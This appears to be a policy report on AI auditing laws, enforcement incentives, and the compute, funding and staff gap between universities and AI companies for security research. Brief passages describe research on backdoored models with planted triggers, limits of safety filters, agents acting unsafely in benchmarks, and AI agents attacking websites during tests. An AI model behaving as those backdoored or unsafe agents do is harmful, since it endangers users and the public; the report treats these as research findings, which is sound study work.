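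California has since started by regulating auditors. Two laws that the governor signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a voluntary state credential for auditors and, from 2029, require anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Illinois will require audits but will have no system for approving auditors, so a developer there could reasonably look for an auditor with a California credential.

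SB 813 also shows how academics can influence a law without producing a technical test. California's governor asked academic experts to write the California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026). The law adopts one of the experts' main recommendations, independent assessment of AI systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The governor has also asked experts whether auditors should work inside frontier companies.

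### Why fines and measurement need each other

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $500,000, and leaving it out breaks a rule that carries a $1 million fine. The example is illustrative, although $1 million is also the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. If auditors catch 80 percent of violations, a company that skips the safeguard can expect to pay an average of 0.8 × $1 million = $800,000. The safeguard is cheaper, so the company buys it. If auditors catch only 10 percent, the expected fine is $100,000, and a company that weighs only these sums will take its chances. In general, such a company complies when

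p × F > C

where p is the chance that auditors catch a violation, F is the fine and C is the cost of the safeguard. Here the company changes its mind when p passes 50 percent.

The expected fine is the catch rate, p, times the fine, F, so raising one has little effect when the other is very low. Research that raises the catch rate from 10 to 80 percent adds $700,000 to the expected fine if the fine is $1 million, and nothing if there is no fine. If a legislature tripled the fine to $3 million but the catch rate stayed at 10 percent, the expected fine would rise only to $300,000, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

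Research can also lower the cost of complying. If a university group found a way to build the same safeguard for $80,000, the company would comply even if the chance of getting caught were only 10 percent.

The tests have to clear companies that comply as well as catch those that don't. Auditors might catch 80 percent of violators but also wrongly accuse 40 percent of compliant companies. With a $1 million fine, a company that buys the $500,000 safeguard would then expect to pay $900,000, including $400,000 in undeserved fines. A company that skips it would expect to pay $800,000, so complying would cost more than violating the rules.

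Real companies also care about lawsuits, customers and their reputations, which makes compliance more attractive than the example suggests. But the $1 million fine is small for the companies concerned. It is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. Better measurement can't make up for a penalty that is too low. If making a model safe meant a delay that cost $20 million, the fine alone would not persuade the company to comply, even if auditors caught every violation.

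### What researchers get from disclosure rules

Rules can also help research. SB 315 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so a university team could compare many models without extracting the information from each document by hand. The redacted audit reports will describe the auditors' methods, which other researchers can criticise and improve. Voluntary records are useful too. *Frontier AI Auditing* tested its list of risks against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms.

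The most valuable information will mostly stay secret. Illinois exempts incident reports, unredacted audits and auditors' working papers from its freedom of information law. The state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention outside researchers. They will have to use an annual report of anonymised totals, the first of which is due by January 2029.

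In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments use both public and confidential reporting by companies. They explain that publication lets academics and civil society help analyse what companies disclose, while confidential reports let a government collect more sensitive details. A reporting law could therefore make officials much better informed and still leave academics with little new data.

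### Powers that only a government has

Research can inform regulation but can't replace it, because researchers lack the legal powers of regulators and courts. If researchers suspect that a company is hiding a bad test result, they can ask to see it, but the company can refuse. If they find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, they can advise a delay but can't stop the release. After an accident, a study may show how the model contributed to the harm, but a court decides who pays. For example, an audit under California's SB 813 is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from a company's model but doesn't settle it.

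A law may give a state only some of these powers. SB 315 requires disclosure, but it has no procedure for blocking a model that an auditor considers dangerous. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day. The law also gives injured people no new right to sue, though it doesn't change their existing rights.

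### Should research come before rules?

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes funding the research. The disagreement is over what governments should require of companies in the meantime.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes developing the research and the rules together. Private auditors would do most of the checking, governments would set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors, and public and private money would pay for better methods. The enforcement example supports this view, because a new test makes a rule enforceable and gets its practical value from that rule. Another argument is that many industries accepted serious outside checks only after a disaster. The United States, for example, made drug approval compulsory after a 1937 medicine killed more than 100 people.

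A law written too early could fix a poor test in place, and companies might learn to pass it without becoming safer. The paper proposes putting lasting goals in the rules and letting the methods change. Some legislators have tried to combine research and rules in one law. In the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3312 would have combined duties on developers with a consortium to create a public computing service called ILCompute. SB 315, a separate bill, kept the duties but left out the consortium.

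Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build up their ability to regulate AI before they impose heavy rules. They call this "radical optionality" because it aims to keep as many options open as possible. They argue that nobody can predict well what future AI systems will do, and that bad rules are hard to remove. Their example is California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. But hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so governments can't wait for a crisis before they start. Winter and Bullock support spending almost without limit on this preparation, even if most of the money turns out to be wasted.

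Their plan still includes several rules. They want companies to publish safety information and report to government now, with audits to follow, and they want legal protection for employees who report dangers. They would delay only the more demanding rules, such as requiring proof that a model is safe before release. They are also concerned mainly with expertise inside government, and the plan involves university research only indirectly.

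The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, has published a more cautious view. In *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025) argued that there was very little evidence about what to regulate, or whether to regulate at all. They recommended developing good measurements first, with a leading role for NIST, and funding academic research generously. They doubted that the country was investing too little in AI research overall, but thought public research had benefits that private work would not provide. They also criticised laws that use a computing threshold to decide which models need close regulation. Illinois later used such a threshold to define a frontier model.

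They do not specify how much evidence would justify a rule, so a government could follow their advice indefinitely. The evidence has also changed since March 2025. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites while companies were testing the agents' hacking skills.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, combined research funding with deregulation. It called for the research programme that became AI Forge and for work on the science of evaluating AI. It also told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold back AI. Agencies awarding AI-related funds were to consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding where its rules might make the money less effective. But the plan also said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation.

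The plan never claims that research makes rules unnecessary, but its priorities in effect favor funding over new restrictions. The best argument for this is that companies and the armed forces already want AI they can rely on. If researchers make safeguards cheaper and better, many developers will adopt them without being required to, and the country avoids the harm of mistaken rules. The $80,000 safeguard in the enforcement example illustrates this. The approach works less well when a safeguard remains expensive and mostly protects people who are not the company's customers, which is the public-good problem discussed earlier.

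By September 2026 the administration had added voluntary commitments. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes a White House accord in which six technology companies pledged to monitor their models' abilities and use independent auditors. The pledge is not binding, so a company that breaks it will not be fined, though it may face embarrassment.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against the idea that regulation should wait for strong evidence. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence, because they have the models and the internal test results. If a government demands proof of harm before it acts, it rewards companies for not looking for harm or not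 publishing what they find. Casper et al. therefore think early regulation should aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because scientists had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused cancer, whereas evidence about some of the worst AI risks is still thin, and sincere people can ask for more. But the argument doesn't depend on those people acting in bad faith. Even a government that honestly wants better evidence will probably have to require companies to provide some of it.

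Casper and his co-authors, like Winter and Bullock, want disclosure rules now. The harder dispute is over rules that would require particular safeguards or delay a release. Disclosure and audits can show that a company has failed to protect the public, but the state can punish the failure only if a rule, or the company's own published framework, required better protection.

### When research answers the wrong question, or answers too late

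Publicly funded research helps a regulator only if it addresses the regulator's problem. In a white paper published in July 2026, the Paris Peace Forum found that research on AI and cyberattacks often does not. The paper came from INTAiC, a project the Forum runs with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, and drew on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries. Policymakers need to know how much AI will increase attackers' capabilities. According to the paper, researchers have no shared starting point for answering this, partly because AI safety and cybersecurity specialists define the threat differently.

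Funding makes the split worse. Researchers said that calls for proposals usually concern either AI development or cybersecurity operations, and that reviewers often lack the expertise to judge a project that combines them. Some work was too practical for a research grant but not ready for funding to deploy finished tools. Several researchers therefore changed their projects to suit the available funding, even though they thought other questions mattered more.

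Slow funding is another problem. Most research funders hold one competition a year and judge proposals in several stages. An American philanthropic funder told the consultation that it needs at least five months to get from a call for proposals to payment. NSF aims to decide on proposals within six months. At the growth rate estimated in early 2026, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 2.4 times as long in that time. Researchers said some threat scenarios became obsolete during project preparation.

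The complaints come from anonymous participants, mostly without figures for how many shared each view. INTAiC also has an interest in the result because it wants to coordinate the funders. But the complaints fit what the paper found about public programmes. Germany and Japan, for example, have created institutes that evaluate AI models but don't fund outside research. Britain's AISI does fund it, and its Challenge Fund can make decisions within about ten weeks.

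Faster decisions would not be enough, because reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. The white paper describes methods that funders in other fields have tried. Some reserve money for risky projects or treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of originality. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has used a lottery to choose among proposals that passed a quality check. The paper found no published evidence that anyone had tried these methods for research on AI and cyberattacks.

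## How far apart are universities and AI companies in money, computing power and people?

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was spending about as much on computing every two hours as the median American university computing department spends on research in a year. The difference in people is less extreme. Companies hire most new PhDs in computing, but few professors leave to join them. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers reported dropping projects for lack of data or colleagues more often than for lack of computing power, which seems hard to reconcile with the difference in hardware.

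### Research budgets and computing bills

In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 93 American departments and schools that award doctorates in computing reported how much external funding they had spent on research. The median was $9.2 million.

The best recent figures for a frontier company come from Anthropic, which filed accounts with the US securities regulator in October 2026 and amended them on 2 November, before a planned sale of shares. Its computing and infrastructure expenses for July to September were $10 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The table shows how long each department's yearly research spending would have covered those expenses.

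| Position among the 93 departments | Research spending in 2025 | Time it would pay for Anthropic's computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $2.0 million | 26 minutes |
| 25th percentile | $3.6 million | 48 minutes |
| Median | $9.2 million | 2 hours |
| 75th percentile | $16.4 million | 3.6 hours |
| 90th percentile | $36.8 million | 8 hours |

Much of this computing is not for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) broke down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year. About $2.4 billion went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free users. By the outlet's estimate, at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. The median department's yearly spending would have covered a little under seven hours of that last part.

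Even this is a poor measure of AI security research, because a department's total covers everything from databases to robotics, and a company's research computing goes largely on making models more capable. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers, so outsiders can't tell how much supports safety work. If safety work used the 5 percent of compute that Gan assumed, it would have cost nearly $450 million in the first half of 2026. At 1 percent, it would have cost about $90 million in those six months, nearly ten times what the median department spends on all its research in a year.

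The gap also looks large per person. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it spent roughly $3.5 million per employee on computing in those nine months. The median American department with 26 to 50 tenure-track professors (those who hold a permanent post or can earn one) spent $10.8 million on research in a year, or about $220,000 to $420,000 per professor. That money has to cover students and postdoctoral researchers as well as machines.

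The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Some of these commitments run until 2045.

### The gap between universities

Some universities are much further behind than others. The department at the 90th percentile spent more than 18 times as much as the one at the 10th. Department size accounts for a good part of this gap. Median spending was $3.25 million for departments with up to 25 tenure-track professors and $25.4 million for the seven departments with more than 75. The 75th percentile among those seven was $86.6 million, which would pay for less than a day of Anthropic's computing.

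Research spending has grown, mostly in the departments that spend the most. Among 57 departments that reported every year, the median rose from $6.6 million in 2020 to $10.0 million in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. Between 2024 and 2025, spending grew by about 60 percent at the 90th percentile, to $45.5 million, but barely moved at the 10th and 25th.

Money for computing research also varies by location. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) examines 146 research-intensive American universities, using federal data for the 2024 financial year. The median for computing research was $6.1 million in states that take part in an NSF programme meant to help them compete for research money, and $14.9 million in the others. A grant programme that treats universities as one group with one problem will therefore misjudge many of them.

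StoreHub (2026), a study of research on data storage, describes the rise in memory and storage prices in 2025 and 2026 as the sharpest on record. It concludes that the rise is widening the gap between the systems academics can afford and those at the research frontier.

### Four GPUs

Universities rarely publish how much computing power an individual researcher can use, so Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics from 35 institutions in several countries for *$100K or 100 Days*. The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024, and about 60 percent of respondents were PhD students. The team recruited them through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people with strong feelings about GPUs may have been more likely to reply.

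The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip for data centres, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on their institutions' own machines, and some waited two or three days for a turn. At 41 percent of respondents' institutions, a job could not run across several connected machines, which limits the size of model a researcher can train.

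Four GPUs running every hour of the year would provide

4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040 GPU-hours

This is an upper limit, since few academics have four GPUs to themselves all year. An academic who gets them for one week a month has about 8,000 GPU-hours a year.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long such machines would take to train several existing models, by timing a few training steps on different chips and extrapolating to a full run. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days. With better settings, four A100s (the data-centre chip before the H100) could train it in 18 days, using 1,728 GPU-hours instead of 4,608. A researcher with the full 35,040 GPU-hours could therefore train it about 20 times a year, enough to test changes one at a time. The 6.9-billion-weight version would take the same four chips 170 days, allowing only two runs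 a year.

Frontier companies seldom publish how many GPU-hours they used to train their largest models, but Illinois's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations allows a rough comparison. An A100 can perform about 310 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, so 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 90 million hours. Four chips would need more than 2,500 years. Real training runs never reach the rated speed, so the actual time would be longer.

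Universities cannot afford even a training run as cheap as DeepSeek's, which cost under $6 million. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. At that price, $6 million would buy about 3.2 million GPU-hours, which is equivalent to running four GPUs for roughly 90 years.

### What a £1 million grant buys

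Suppose a university wins £1 million for a three-year project. All the figures in its budget here are illustrative:

- Overhead at 50 percent of direct costs takes £333,000.
- Two researchers at £60,000 a year each, including pensions and payroll taxes, take £360,000.
- Travel and small items take about £7,000.
- The remaining £300,000 is for computing.

The computing budget is $390,000 at $1.30 to the pound. It buys about 210,000 GPU-hours at $1.85 an hour, enough to run eight GPUs continuously for three years. That is twice the ceiling for the typical academic in the survey, but less than 0.25 percent of the GPU-hours needed to reach the Illinois threshold.

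The $1.85 is a 2024 price for an older chip and requires a five-year commitment, which a three-year project could not make. Shorter rentals generally cost more. Anthropic blamed much of its third-quarter operating loss on $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term deals.

Buying can be cheaper than renting. In 2024 a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, so the same budget would have bought about two machines, or 16 GPUs. The university would also have needed electricity, space and somebody to keep them running.

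Hiring a third researcher would cost another £180,000 and leave £120,000 for computing, enough to keep about three GPUs running instead of eight. The professor has to choose between two researchers with eight GPUs and three researchers with three, and which team would learn more depends on the experiment.

### How companies came to build nearly all the notable models

In the early 2010s universities still trained many of the largest AI models. In 2023 Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson discussed how access to compute was dividing the field. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects in more detail, using a dataset of 650 notable models, defined as those that were highly cited, historically important or the best at some task when they appeared. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share from academic teams fell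 from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022 teams made up only of company researchers produced about 81 percent.

Besiroglu and colleagues also collected data on the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. Teams with a company author used hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30 percent of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, but the equipment of the rest overlapped considerably with that of academics.

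The cost of leading models has risen very quickly. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Google spent less than $1,000 on computing for its first transformer model in 2017 and almost $200 million for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Language models still use the transformer design.

Those studies describe an earlier period. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. This count is not exactly comparable with the earlier series, because it covers all notable models rather than only the largest quarter. Academics once had a larger share of the notable models that needed little compute, but by 2024 they had apparently lost that too.

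Allen and Taufer also say that the compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, which means it grows more than fivefold in a year. If a government doubled its universities' computing power every year, the universities would still fall further behind.

A count of notable models is a narrow measure of research, however, because it leaves out work such as a university group's discovery of an attack on somebody else's model. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that academics were increasingly studying models that companies had trained and released. At NeurIPS, the number of papers that used or studied Google's open-weight model BERT rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues also pointed out that academic research is more varied and often doesn't need much compute, so part of the hardware gap comes from what academics choose to study.

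### Pay, and where PhDs go

The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives median pay in American computing departments in July 2025, on the usual nine-month academic contract:

| Post | Median nine-month pay |
|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | $66,504 |
| Assistant professor | $131,032 |
| Full professor | $203,943 |

Many professors can add to this salary over the summer. At the same monthly rate, an assistant professor would earn about $175,000 for a full year. The figures cover all of computing, and professors who work on AI may well earn more.

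The association surveys only universities, so its figures can't show how much more companies pay. Among people who earned doctorates in the United States in 2024, those going into industry expected higher median salaries in every broad field than those going into postdoctoral or other academic posts. Researchers at a frontier company can also receive shares, so salary may be only part of their pay.

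Most new PhDs in computing go to companies. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* covers 2,093 people who earned doctorates at American departments in 2024–25. Departments knew what kind of job 1,515 of them had taken. Of these, 61.7 percent had gone into industry, 32.2 percent into academia and 2.9 percent into government. Depending on what the other 578 did, industry's share of all 2,093 could be anywhere between 45 and 72 percent. "Industry" here means any company, including banks and small software firms.

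The share of new PhDs going to industry has not risen steadily. Among departments that reported every year, it was 60.4 percent in 2020, 63.1 percent in 2022, 54.8 percent in 2024 and 61.4 percent in 2025. So the boom that followed ChatGPT has not obviously changed the proportion who choose companies, though it may have changed which companies they choose and which graduates the universities keep. Those departments awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, one and a half times as many as in 2020. New enrolments fell by 15 percent in 2025, so the number of graduates may fall in a few years.

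Few of the professors who leave their departments go to companies. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* found that moves to industry made up 7.5 percent of the departures that 109 departments reported in 2025, compared with 39 percent for retirement and 38 percent for jobs at other universities. These percentages don't measure lost expertise, which can be substantial when a university's only expert in attacks on AI models leaves.

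Companies may harm universities more by competing for the people universities are trying to hire. Departments filled only 78 percent of the assistant professor posts they advertised in 2025. When departments gave a main reason for leaving a post of any rank unfilled, 46 percent said candidates had turned down their offers, while 21 percent had found nobody who met their goals. The survey doesn't record where those candidates went, and many probably joined other universities. In the departments that reported every year, the number of professors fell at all three tenure-track ranks in 2025, for the first time since at least 2020.

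The companies' size also matters. The roughly 120 American departments in the salary survey employed 4,807 tenure-track professors across all areas of computing. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, though many of them do jobs unrelated to research. Its staff grew by about 170 percent in a year, an increase of more than 3,000 people.

### Why many researchers worried more about people and data

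Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, tested the common belief that a lack of computing power is the main constraint on AI researchers. They surveyed people in the United States in mid-2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia and 29 percent in industry. The survey drew on a list of about 31,000 names, mostly people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, so the respondents may not be typical.

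The researchers described their most significant project of the previous five years. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their current budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

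Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. Academics had spent less money on computing for their most demanding project, but Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the GPU-hours they had used. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the future. A fuller report on the survey from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where the team worked, found that most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry.

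These findings can be true even though companies have far more hardware. One reason is that some GPUs can do in an hour what takes others several hours. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, four RTX 3090s, which are desktop chips, would take 77 days to train Pythia-1B, while four H100s would take eight. An academic with the older chips would therefore use almost ten times as many GPU-hours to train the same model. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics might use cheaper, slower chips, but preferred to measure GPU-hours because more people could report them and because many universities had already paid for their machines.

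The enormous training runs also involve few people. If 950 researchers at a company used 10,000 GPU-hours each and another 50 shared a run of 90 million, the typical answer in a staff survey would be 10,000 GPU-hours, which is within reach of many universities. Only 120 of those who completed the real survey worked in industry, and Gelles and colleagues had found company staff partly by looking for machine learning engineers at any kind of employer. Very few respondents reported very heavy use, so the team put everyone above 50,000 GPU-hours in one group when it compared levels of concern, which would place a 90-million-hour run alongside a project a thousand times smaller.

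Researchers also adapt their projects to the compute they have. One respondent would have liked more compute but chose projects that did not need it, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. Researchers who never plan to train a large model have no such project to abandon for lack of GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the same habit as a loss to the field, because academic groups often decide not to run controlled experiments on how models are trained.

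In the Gelles survey, respondents who used more compute were more concerned about future access to it, and the academics who used the most were the most worried of all. Seventy-six percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute. A smaller experiment may still produce a paper, but it may no longer answer the original question.

The survey is also more than four years old, and it treats talent and compute as separate things to buy, a distinction that has since weakened. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. A laboratory with plenty of compute can now use some of it for work it would once have hired programmers to do. University researchers can pay for the same kind of help, but the money comes from the same budget as students and experiments.

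The survey is a good reason for governments not to spend all their support money on chips. Asked which kinds of government support would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. A grant lets a group hire a student or rent GPUs, whichever it needs more. Gelles and colleagues also warned that if a government offers compute to everyone, academics who already use a lot may take it up fastest, which would widen the gap between them and other academics.

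## What AI security research can universities do with the resources they have?

A large part of AI security research needs only mathematics, an open-weight model or paid use of a commercial one, so university groups can do it. They can't afford to train a frontier model, and they can't study the inside of one without its owner's help. Research on open-weight models partly makes up for this, but its results don't always hold for frontier models.

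### Bagchi's case for universities

Saurabh Bagchi, a computer engineering professor at Purdue University, compares universities and companies in *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, a two-part essay for Communications of the ACM in 2025. He credits companies with advantages in compute, data and well-paid staff, but argues that each matters less than it seems. He sides with universities, mainly because academics are freer to criticise AI products.

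Bagchi accepts that no university team will train a leading model, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars. But Meta, Google and Mistral have released trained models that anyone can use, and fine-tuning one of them (training it a little further for a particular purpose) costs far less than training one from scratch.

Published research mostly supports him. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models among those accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, the same number that Khandelwal and colleagues found a typical academic could use. Researchers worked most often with Meta's open-weight Llama models. Security papers used fewer GPUs than most, though the difference was not statistically significant.

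These figures show what researchers managed to do with their GPUs, which may not be what they wanted to do. They are also incomplete, because only about one team in six reported how many GPUs it had used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the first author's account. Sixty-five authors had used more GPUs than they reported, and 21 had used fewer. Only 13 percent of the papers dealt with pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

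Bagchi replies that fine-tuning needs much less data than the original training did, and that researchers can download large public collections of text. That answers the question about training data, but security researchers also need to know what happens when people use a finished product, and the companies have nearly all the evidence about that. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, lists users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and internal test results among the things outsiders can't see. The public collections of conversations are old or give only totals.

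Bagchi estimates that a research scientist at Google DeepMind starts at about $150,000 a year and soon earns about $250,000. A doctoral student at a top American university gets $25,000 to $35,000, and a postdoctoral researcher $60,000 to $90,000. He points out that universities now pay AI professors more, that many professors also work part-time for companies, and that talented students keep arriving from around the world and accept low pay while they learn.

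The supply of students looks less secure because new doctoral enrolments in American computing departments fell in 2025. Universities get several years of inexpensive work from talented people, then lose most of them to companies just as they become experts.

Bagchi also argues that important ideas depend more on imagination than on resources. His examples are backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and recurrent neural networks, an early design for handling sequences such as text. Both came from universities, but the work he has in mind dates mainly from the 1980s, when testing an idea about neural networks did not require thousands of GPUs.

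### What each kind of research requires

| Kind of research | Main requirement | Can a university group do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and proofs | Skilled people and time | Yes |
| Experiments on open-weight models | A few GPUs for a small model, many more for the largest | Yes, for small and medium-sized models |
| Black-box tests of commercial models | Fees for using the model | Yes, as long as the company provides access |
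| Work on the internals of frontier models | The model's weights | Only with the company's help |
| Experiments on training at full scale | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | No |

Theory can produce results about models that nobody has built yet. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters, separate programs that check a user's request before it reaches a model or check the model's answer. Developers want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects, but the researchers proved that, for some models, no such filter can reliably tell harmful requests from innocent ones. Five of the six researchers worked at universities (LMU Munich, Berkeley, Stanford and Maryland) and one at Apple.

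The proof relies on a standard type of assumption in cryptography, that some problems can't be solved with less than a certain amount of computation. It also uses a specially constructed model, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show that the filters on any existing product will fail. But it does rule out a general guarantee that a fast filter makes a model safe. A company that claims this about its own model has to give evidence about that particular model, and Ball and colleagues argue that black-box access won't be enough to provide it.

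Experiments on open-weight models can be very cheap. Lee and colleagues, an academic team, tested whether steering vectors from a small model would also work in a larger one. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make a behaviour more or less likely. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that vectors from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights had the expected effects in a model with 8 billion. In another pair of models, a vector that reduced toxic language worked equally well in the larger one. The experiments used less than $80 of GPU time.

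*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) is a black-box test with 191 tasks in which models try to find weaknesses in schemes for encrypting or signing data. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich, the University of Haifa, Technische Universität Berlin and Tel Aviv University built it with Anthropic. Five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the schemes in the easier tier and 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one.

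A company can withdraw this kind of access at any time. On 12 June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by pausing them for everyone (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). A research group in the middle of an experiment with either model would have had to wait or start again with another one.

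The clearest examples of work inside a frontier model come from companies. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a much smaller and weaker model, to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Only OpenAI could run this experiment on GPT-4, because it had the weights needed to retrain the model, but a university group can run the same experiment on a pair of open-weight models.

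Experiments on full-scale training are further out of reach because a fair comparison needs at least two training runs. To learn whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a frontier model safer, a team would have to train the model once with the documents and once without. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained many models to work out the best-known formulas for how models improve with size and data. Universities can make these comparisons on small models, such as the billion-weight Pythia.

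Governments probably fund much of the university work, although few papers list their funders. Hao and colleagues identified the type of funder in only 998 papers. About 85 percent of these credited a government, 29 percent a company and 10 percent a foundation, and some credited more than one. The figures cover all research on large general-purpose models, so the proportions for security research could differ.

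### When findings on open models hold for frontier models

Universities would lose little by studying small models if these resembled frontier models closely enough. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, argue that safety methods transfer reliably, and they want governments to require companies to release small versions of their frontier models.

Upadhyay and colleagues draw mainly on the study by Lee and colleagues and an experiment by their co-author Oozeer and others. Oozeer's team used models with a planted flaw that made them misbehave whenever their input contained a certain trigger. The team took a steering vector from a model with half a billion weights and adapted it to two larger models, which cut their rate of misbehaviour from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. Upadhyay and colleagues think this works because models trained on similar data represent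 concepts in similar ways.

The largest model that either team steered had 8 billion weights. Bagchi describes even the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 as decidedly smaller than the leading models. The evidence makes it plausible that these methods would work in a frontier model, but neither team tested one. Using a steering vector also requires access to the model's internal activity, so a university that developed one for a frontier model would need the company that owns the model to try it.

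Findings about how models behave can be less reliable guides. *SayDo* (2026) compared what six models said an imaginary robot should do with what they did when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Across 11 hazardous tasks, the average rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in conversation to 47 percent with the arm. But the whole increase came from the three open-weight models:

| Open-weight model | Unsafe in conversation | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
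|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The closed models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed no measurable change. Researchers who had tested only the open-weight models would have wrongly concluded that language models in general become far more dangerous when they can act. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because companies also train their models differently.

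*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tested 20 models as agents in risky situations, gives a more encouraging result. Open-weight models acted unsafely in 36.5 to 52 percent of cases, compared with 16.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safest model. But all 20 acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do what the user had asked. A researcher with only open-weight models would have overestimated how often frontier models act unsafely but correctly identified when they are most likely to do so.

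The age of the model matters too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models were safer even after allowing for size, so an older open-weight model may have problems that developers have since reduced. Researchers often prefer an older model because others have already studied it, which makes it easy to mistake its problems for current ones.

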